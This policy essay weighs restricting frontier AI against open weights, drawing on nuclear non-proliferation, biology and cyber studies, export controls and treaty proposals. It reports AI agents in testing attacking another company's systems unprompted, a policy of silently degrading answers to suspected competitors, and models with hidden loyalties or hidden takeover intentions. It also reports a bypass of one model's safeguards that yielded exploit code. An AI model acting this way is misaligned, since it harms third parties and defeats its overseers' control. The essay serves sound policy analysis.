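Even if governments can delay access to frontier models by only a few months, they still have to decide whether they should. The premises about accidents, unreasonable use and weak checks all bear on that decision, but each applies differently to software than to nuclear weapons.

### The 2015 exchange

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that planned to give its work away. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained why to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought a world with many AIs was probably better than one with few. Levy asked whether giving the work away would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than any other,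 with nothing to counteract it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied with a parable in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* In 1920 a group of rich and clever people fears that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world, because one power could control all the uranium. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Ford Model T, but it blows up the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. The group sends instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

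In Bostrom's "easy nukes", somebody eventually wants to destroy a city. The bomb in Alexander's parable kills everyone even if nobody is evil, because some people build it badly, so the parable belongs with the premise about accidents. Alexander made the same point about AI by replacing Dr. Evil with "Dr. Amoral", a developer who means no harm but skips the safety work to finish first. If careful researchers publish their methods, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately, and the most careless developer in the world determines how fast everyone works.

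Alexander also thought Musk and Altman exaggerated the danger of monopoly. He wrote that governments restrain companies that grow too powerful, and that apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States had mostly not exploited its years as the only nuclear power. But his case assumed that AI might go from weak to superhuman very quickly and that its makers would struggle to control it. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

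### Alexander's position in 2026

By August 2026 Alexander was neutral. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he had once imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. But progress turned out to take enormous amounts of compute, so people who download a model today can use it but can't turn it into a stronger one.

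Another of his reasons is that closed models are about six months ahead, which leaves some time to prepare for what open models will be able to do next. He also argues that nobody, including the big companies, yet knows how to align AI reliably, so open-weight hobbyists are not undermining a working solution. Finally, he values models that users own, and thinks open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

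Alexander's main reason is political. He thinks governments rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one. He expects that criminals with open models will probably cause an expensive or deadly incident, and that governments will then ban such models without any help from campaigners. He would rather save political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

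This plan works only if a small disaster comes before a large one. Suppose somebody attempts a biological attack once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling the deaths in such an attack to multiplying them a thousandfold. If attempts come at random, there is a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, that none happens during that year and governments get no warning from a smaller attack. The numbers are invented, but Alexander calls this the strongest counterargument. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking, which happens every day, would alarm governments first.

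### Accidents when the software acts

A nuclear weapon does nothing until a person or a faulty device sets it off. Many AI models now work as agents, which take a series of steps towards a goal they are given, such as writing and running programs. An agent can therefore cause an accident without a malfunction or a false alarm, by carrying out a legitimate instruction in a way that nobody chose. In 2015, Alexander compared this to the programmer's complaint that computers do what you tell them instead of what you meant. His example was Google Maps, which occasionally gave directions that involved walking across an ocean. Google could correct its maps, but he feared that a much more capable system might resist correction.

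In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Any plan to restrict frontier models would still have allowed OpenAI to have them, so it would not have prevented this accident. Daalder recounts that Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar attacks by its models that it had not noticed before. This suggests that there may be more such accidents than we know of, as there are with nuclear weapons.

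The number of people and companies that hold AI models is a poor guide to the risk of accidents. Leading companies run many copies of the strongest models before anyone fully knows what those models can do. Someone who downloads an older model gets a weaker one that other people have already tried. But that person may not monitor it at all, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can correct or withdraw a flawed model for every customer at once.

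Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way, so their accidents are not independent. A thousand people using the same model may add less risk than a thousand using different models, but a single flaw in the shared model could affect all of its users in the same week.

Gibbons, comparing nuclear weapons with AI in War on the Rocks, notes that armed forces try to keep every warhead safe, secure and under control. AI companies, by contrast, need as many people as possible to use their models, because that is how they earn money. This commercial pressure applies to closed models as much as to open ones.

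### Marginal risk

Deliberate harm with AI is usually misuse by a customer or by someone who has downloaded a model. A release matters only if it makes such harm more likely or more severe than existing tools already do. This increase is its marginal risk. A model that repeats instructions found in a library book adds little, but one that can also explain why an experiment failed may add a great deal.

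The American company Reflection used this test when it released the weights of its Beam model in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially increase the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because withholding Beam would hardly hinder a terrorist who could download a similar Chinese model.

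But every release also raises the baseline for the next one. If each new model increased the expected harm by only 5 percent, twenty releases would multiply it by about 2.7, and every developer could truthfully say that its model had added little. To measure the total increase, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who do not.

Reflection also found in its tests that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests. Those refusals stop only casual users, since Beam's weights are public.

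### Evidence from biology

Two studies from February 2026 made that comparison for biology, and their results look contradictory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best mid-2025 models with their safety filters switched off.

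Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Somewhat more of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, and the group tended to get further through the other procedures. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, the result surprised many experts.

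In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices used computers to answer difficult biology questions and solve long problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the study was small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing the programming, and some of them had experience evaluating AI models.

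*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reconciles the two results by suggesting that AI helps more with knowledge than with manual skill. If so, laboratory skill would be a bottleneck, a little like fissile material, except that people can acquire it by practising and inspectors can't count it. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A study of beginners may therefore understate how much AI would help a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained chemists. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025.

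### Evidence from cyberattacks

Hacking requires no laboratory, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the unreleased Anthropic model took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could do before April 2025.

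A month later, a newer version took over the same network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unbeaten network in three of ten, according to the institute's report, as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. The institute shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

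The simulated networks had no active defenders or security tools, so the results don't show whether the model could break into a well-defended system, as The Decoder notes. The institute concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggeration because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines this dispute. If the sceptics are right, Mythos was less exceptional, but this also means the dangerous ability was already more common.

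These tests had no comparison group of hackers without AI, so they measure the AI's ability rather than its marginal risk. An agent that performs most of an attack might mainly save an expert criminal time, but someone who cannot hack would get almost all of their ability from it.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Altman's reply about Dr. Evil assumed that good AIs could stop bad ones. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten revenge, but it cannot use them to shield a city or undo an explosion. AI, by contrast, can protect people directly. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it, and once every user installs the repair, attackers can't exploit the flaw, whether or not they fear punishment.

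In a similar case, security researchers have for years used automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download many of these tools free. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the tools eventually helped mainly defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do and have fuller access to them. They also acknowledge that the early internet was chaotic and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

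Defenders still have the harder task, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose an attacker's model can find 100 serious flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital has a 99 percent chance of repairing each one in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If the hospital raises its success rate to 99.9 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and a hospital can add other protections, but the example shows why repairing most of the flaws may not be enough.

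Repair is also slower than discovery. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws in roughly six weeks, and that the hard part was now checking, reporting and fixing them. By 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to other security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. Without those details, outsiders can't easily tell whether defenders are ahead of attackers.

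Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the worry that biology favours attackers by pointing out that an attacker must also obtain materials and equipment and know how to use them. Governments can require firms that make custom DNA to screen what they sell, and can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker learned from an AI, a textbook or a colleague.

### The case for openness

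In July 2026 a Chinese company released the weights of Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how the American government considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories. Many technology companies feared a wider crackdown. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter they published on 24 July, asks Washington not to restrict open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

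The letter first argues on economic grounds that open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and that they protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model. They add that closed models can also fail or be stolen in ways that outsiders never see, and that each one is a single point of failure if everyone depends on a few of them.

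The signatories had interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Microsoft sells computing time. Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted testing to settle the question. His answer did not settle what should happen to an open model that fails the test.

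In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that societies address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In a later essay, they call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single point of control. One cheaper training method could defeat it, and a country that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

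They also expect the controls to grow, because a government trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to strong closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They cite the American government's past treatment of encryption software as an arms export, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually lifted most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

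Kapoor and Narayanan concede that briefly restricting a new model can help defenders prepare. They also concede that their own remedy, resilience, requires a lot of unglamorous work from Congress, agencies, hospitals and schools, and American governments have done such work badly. Resilience and restriction are therefore more compatible than the debate suggests. They conflict more sharply over disasters that must not happen even once. People recovered from early computer worms, but that is little reason to expect that they would recover from an engineered pandemic.

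Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a different reason why it might be safer for more than one country to have powerful AI. In the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, recorded in June 2026, he suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI "might be even a stabilizing thing". He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had them, and credits parity with preventing a war between the superpowers.

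Parity in AI would deter an attack only if the victim could still strike back, and nobody knows whether it could after a successful cyberattack. The balance Mallaby suggests would also not last if the first country to build superhuman AI gained a permanent lead, though he doubts that it would.

Mallaby wants the United States and China to keep Mythos-level models from criminals, terrorists and rogue states, as the superpowers tried to do with nuclear weapons. He would relax American chip controls a little in exchange for a Chinese promise not to publish such models. He thinks the balance between states could improve if a second government had a strong AI, but not if every criminal organisation in the world had one, so his argument is not a case for open weights.

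### The case for restriction

Anthropic tried a short restriction with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would withhold the model from the public and give it to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

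The model had found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day, criminals could have used it to look for the same flaws before the owners repaired them. In October the company moved to three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

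The company that runs a closed model can also cut off access to it, which Mallaby calls a kill switch. He describes a large cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI until the companies cut them off. A developer can't do this once a model has been downloaded. But customers who depend on a closed model also have reason to fear losing access. According to Mallaby, the American government told Anthropic in June not to supply Mythos to foreigners, and the company withdrew it from all users.

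Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, wants governments to own the most dangerous AI as well as regulate it. He asks why private companies may own a technology that their own leaders compare to nuclear material when no company may own a nuclear weapon. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he calls the idea outlandish. Government ownership would remove the pressure to release models for profit, but a government that owned a frontier model would have less reason to inspect it strictly.

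### Restriction and the power of those who keep access

Restricting models leaves a few people with more power over everyone else. Gibbons compares AI executives to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons and finds that the executives face fewer restraints. Voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their illegal orders. AI executives are unelected and answer to investors, and employees who object can do little except protest or resign.

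Mallaby doubts that investors restrain AI companies much. He says founders of successful technology companies often receive shares with ten votes each, while investors decline even to take a seat on the board. He includes OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with such weak oversight.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski gives an example of how a company can use its control over access. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its model might silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competing AI. Researchers objected, and the company dropped the policy. Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. He proposes a publicly supported research centre with enough compute for independent scientists to work on frontier models. The centre would be another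 organisation with frontier models, but it would have no products to sell.

A more serious danger is that someone could use restricted AI to seize control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that, until now, anyone taking power by force has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

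Davidson and colleagues identify three routes to this. A head of state or company could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Developers could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army or government later uses. Or a small group could have sole access to AI systems with unmatched abilities, such as planning or hacking. Restricting models makes sole access more likely, but publishing them would not necessarily prevent the other two routes. An army might still use a closed model with a hidden loyalty, and access to an open model would not give a leader's opponents an army.

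This is a stronger version of the worry about weak checks. A model trained to obey would replace an officer who might refuse orders, and a copy of that model would not give an independent second opinion. No such coup has happened, so the argument rests on what future systems may be able to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions, which would be much more restrictive than giving everyone access.

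### Checks that do not require more holders

Some remedies give more people a say in how a company uses or releases a model without giving them the model itself.

| Remedy | Who gains a say | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Outside testers | Release of a model with a known danger | Testers may miss something or depend on the company |
| Licence | A government agency | Release or use that breaks set conditions | Officials can use it to punish or favour companies |
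| Staged release | Early users, if the company listens to them | Misuse before defenders have prepared | Ends when a similar open model appears |
| National kill switches | Governments of countries that use the model | Continued misuse of a hosted model | Useless for downloaded weights |

Like Amodei, Mallaby favours compulsory tests before release. He would also offer other countries their own kill switches if they set up responsible safety institutes, so that a European factory would not depend entirely on a decision in Washington.

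Tests before release would come too late to prevent accidents like the one in July, which happened during a company's own testing. Preventing those requires rules for what happens inside the company and someone independent enough to stop an experiment. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace may hesitate to do that.

Licensing is the most forceful of these remedies and the most open to abuse. Gibbons recounts that the American defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company objected to certain uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts found the label unlawful. An agency with power over every release could put similar pressure on any developer, so a licensing law would need published standards and a right of appeal. Those safeguards would slow decisions, but delay matters less when approving a model release than when responding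 to a missile warning.

Open weights need the strictest test before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A developer could let defenders use an open-weight model for some months before publishing it, giving them time to fix the flaws they find with it. Staged release requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, whether or not the weights are eventually published. Anthropic's first eleven partners were mostly large American technology companies, plus one bank.

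## Who would be left out if access to advanced AI were restricted

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. Their hospitals, banks and ministries use models from the United States or China, so a restriction in either country can cut off people who had no part in the decision. Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that it lets the leading countries keep their advantage while limiting everyone else. The same complaint applies to restrictions on AI, which may harm the excluded countries more than the nuclear limits do.

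### What a country would give up

A country that renounces nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations, because inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapon-grade uranium. The beneficial and harmful uses of AI are harder to separate, because a model that can find the flaws in a hospital's software is useful both to the hospital and to anyone who wants to attack it. A country without advanced AI may miss out on this kind of protection, as well as on economic growth and new medicines.

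A country denied the best AI loses more the further behind it falls. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that access would raise its annual growth from 2 to 3 percent. After ten years without access, it would be about 9 percent poorer than with it. If it always got the same models six months late, it would be only about half a percent poorer. This suggests that a short delay costs little in ordinary economic terms.

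Cyber-defence is different, because a bank in Mumbai or Nairobi that has to wait for the open-weight version of a model gets it on the same day as criminals do.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for cyber-defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

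The letter did not explain the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners could still get this ability despite the order. Anthropic was losing business and had good reason to play down the danger, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

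The department based the order on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

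On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later it told the company that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter against Amazon's technique and promised the American government earlier access to its future models for testing.

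The order looks more like a hasty response to a security report than a plan to preserve an American lead, since it hurt a leading American company, cut off American users and lasted only 18 days. Its effects were still unequal, because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Foreign governments also learned that Washington could remove a model from their hospitals and banks in one evening. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment).

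### India's response

India had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access, weeks before the order. In *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026), Neehar Pathare, the head of an Indian security company, said businesses would have to return to older tools and take weeks instead of hours to repair flaws. Pankit Desai, another security executive, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback. Both men sell cyber-defence, and the interruption was too short to test Pathare's estimate.

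India's senior technology official, S. Krishnan, raised the reliability of access to American AI in Washington on 25 June. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him as saying that if India was to build public services on American AI, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He received an assurance that "trusted partners" would not have trouble with access. This assurance resembles the exemption that India won from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008. It helps India, but it depends on American goodwill and does nothing for countries that Washington trusts less.

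The Indian government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that the leading laboratories have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, in some cases over a million, and that India would need to spend tens of billions of dollars to catch up. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that some of the country's best-known technology executives, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, would rather concentrate on applications. Applications are cheaper to build, but they still depend on a model that someone has to develop.

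A third possibility is to buy from several countries and run open-weight models on Indian computers. The lawyer Thomas Vallianeth recommended this in comments to Business Standard in July, calling access to models "a supply-chain risk". But many of the best open-weight models come from China, which was considering limits of its own.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or license, 23 of them in AI. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that passed any of three thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), or a place among the world's ten best models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had passed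 the first threshold by 20 October and that four had passed the second. The third is vague because the draft does not name a ranking.

The Chinese draft and the American order restrict almost opposite things.

| | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any model above one of the thresholds |
| Foreigners' use through a website, app or paid connection | Required a licence | Unrestricted |
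| Transfer of weights abroad | Required a licence | Requires a licence, with automatic approval for open-source releases |
| Technology already public | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Exempt |
| Status | Withdrawn after 18 days | Consultation closed on 15 November |

The Chinese exemptions would let an Indian company keep using a Chinese model through a paid connection, but Beijing could later cut that connection, as Washington did in June. Beijing could not cut off weights stored on the company's own computers, but the draft requires a licence for those. The restriction is mild for now because approval is automatic. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, two leading Chinese developers registered under the interim rules and completed open releases within a week.

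China's commerce ministry gives safety reasons much like the American ones. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's concern that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI that writes harmful code to attack critical infrastructure. The draft would ban exports of that technology and require a licence to export AI that helps people find software flaws, which foreign defenders need as much as attackers do. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reports that the ministry promises easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's version of trusted partners.

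Analyst Ryan Etzcorn told The Straits Times (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026) that China's export-control list targets industries in which the country has a growing lead. The list also includes solar-panel technology, which fear of terrorism does not easily explain. China's motive is therefore probably mixed, as it was for the nuclear powers.

### What the other countries want

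In September 2026 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the changes AI brings must not create new divides. Outlook India reports that he urged developing countries to use their existing organisations to stop others from pushing their concerns aside, and to share the AI tools they develop. Krishnan's request in June is in some tension with this, because a promise of reliable access for trusted partners would put India on the better side of a new divide.

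The same month, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked for more restraint. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories want compulsory tests before companies deploy a frontier model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of ability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

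The signatories want companies to show restraint in how they build and release the strongest models, "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also want access to the finished product and to the expertise needed to judge it. Restraint and access are compatible up to a point, since a test that stops a dangerous release protects Kenya as much as California. They conflict when a model passes the test for some users but not for others, because somebody then has to decide whether a Kenyan bank counts as a safe customer.

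Neither the United States nor China signed the statement. It is not binding and does not specify which abilities would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Later, on 9 November, governments and several large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026).

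Whether access or restraint matters more to a country depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four scenarios based on how fast the best AI improves and how large its "frontier premium" is, meaning its advantage over open-source and other cheap models. In the scenario they call Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The United States then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems for itself, which divides the world into countries that have access to them and countries that don't.

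Their advice for almost every scenario is to control something that the leaders need. The Netherlands already does this through ASML's chipmaking machines, but most countries have nothing comparable. It would help them more if free models were nearly as good as American ones, because losing access to an American model would then matter little. But dangerous abilities would then already be widespread, and these countries would have more use for restraint than for guaranteed access.

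### Chips for Peace

Some researchers have proposed that other countries accept restrictions on AI in exchange for benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and, under Article VI, disarmament talks, but it set no penalty for the five nuclear-weapon states if the talks failed.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes more definite benefits for member countries. All members would hold their frontier developers to common safety standards and help keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights from non-members. The countries that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to poorer members. Those members could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe wants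 the poorer members to lead in drafting these promises, partly because many developing countries are disappointed with the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology.

This improves on Article VI, because anyone can count dollars or computing hours, whereas governments can argue endlessly about whether a negotiation was in good faith. Its weakness is the penalty for breaking the rules, which could be expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and models. That would be a disaster for Kenya, but the United States designs the chips and makes many of the models, so it would lose much less. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could in theory stop supplying the factories and machines that American companies rely on, which is a stronger threat than the non-nuclear states could make. But all three depend on American military protection and would be reluctant to try.

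O'Keefe also worries that a recipient might take the shared chips and weights and then leave, so he wants benefits that survive a recipient's defection without helping it. The safest benefit for the donor to offer is use of a model on its own computers, because it can switch off that access. India lost this kind of access in June. Chips on the recipient's own soil, or cash paid in advance, would protect the recipient better but expose the donor to more of the risk.

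He acknowledges other difficulties. Governments may be lenient with their own leading companies, and making them regulate AI they develop themselves for national security would be even harder. Arms-control organisations also tend to be short of money. The leaders could fail to deliver for any of these reasons, and the plan has no strong remedy for them.

### NPT+

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare several ways to govern AI with military uses. One is "NPT+", a system in which states prevent the technology from spreading and agree on clear norms for its use. They find that, of the arrangements among many countries, only NPT+ has a strong precedent for powerful military technologies.

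On this definition, countries without the most advanced AI would give up the chance to acquire it. Countries that already had it would keep it but accept limits on how they used it. Those without it would be safer from its further spread and would get whatever protection the norms gave them.

Under NPT+, the leaders would make a kind of promise that they have kept better than Article VI. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, but none of them has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Giving up a particular use of a technology is easier than giving up the technology. However, everybody would know if a government broke the norm against nuclear attack, whereas a government that used AI to break into another country's power grid might deny it for years.

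If the leaders broke the norms, the other countries could protest, impose sanctions or start to build frontier models themselves. Building their own models would take years, and they would start further behind than if they had never agreed to wait. Inspection would not help much if it followed the nuclear pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA mostly inspects regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive. They also find no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

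They do not think NPT+ would be enough in every case. One alternative they consider is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. The leaders would have to give up their own frontier projects along with everyone else. This would be a much more equal bargain, so the leaders would be less likely to accept it.

### Why a rival would refuse

China could refuse either bargain and keep building its own models. According to Hatz, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues contrasts the failure of the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two superpowers could agree on the treaty once each could destroy the other, because both then benefited from keeping the bomb away from other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments will reach a similar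 agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

This is a problem for Chips for Peace if it starts as a club of American allies that denies chips to China. O'Keefe leaves open whether China might join, but Beijing would probably not accept rules written to keep it behind. The leaders stopped disagreeing about nuclear proliferation when their interests matched, whether or not the terms were fair to everyone else. The same could happen with AI. By October 2026 Washington and Beijing had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Such a system would make a crisis between them less likely. But if they warned only each other about rogue software, it could still hit a hospital in Nairobi that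 had received no warning, which is why the Finland–Norway signatories want governments to share incident reports more widely.

### When restriction would be worth accepting

Defenders of restriction can reply that countries without frontier AI also suffer when somebody misuses it. An engineered virus would spread to countries that had never trained a model, which often have fewer vaccines and hospital beds. A poor country might therefore gain more from preventing a pandemic than a rich country would, even if it had no say in who could use the AI.

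The reply is strongest for dangers like this, where the excluded country could do little to protect itself even with the best models. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because if criminals can already get a capable model, keeping a better one from a country's defenders makes that country less safe.

A government could weigh the two sides like this. Let B be the yearly cost of losing access, R the yearly losses from misuse that the restriction prevents, and S the value of the benefits that the leaders promise. If the government believes that the leaders will keep their promise with probability q, it gains from the bargain when

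R + qS > B

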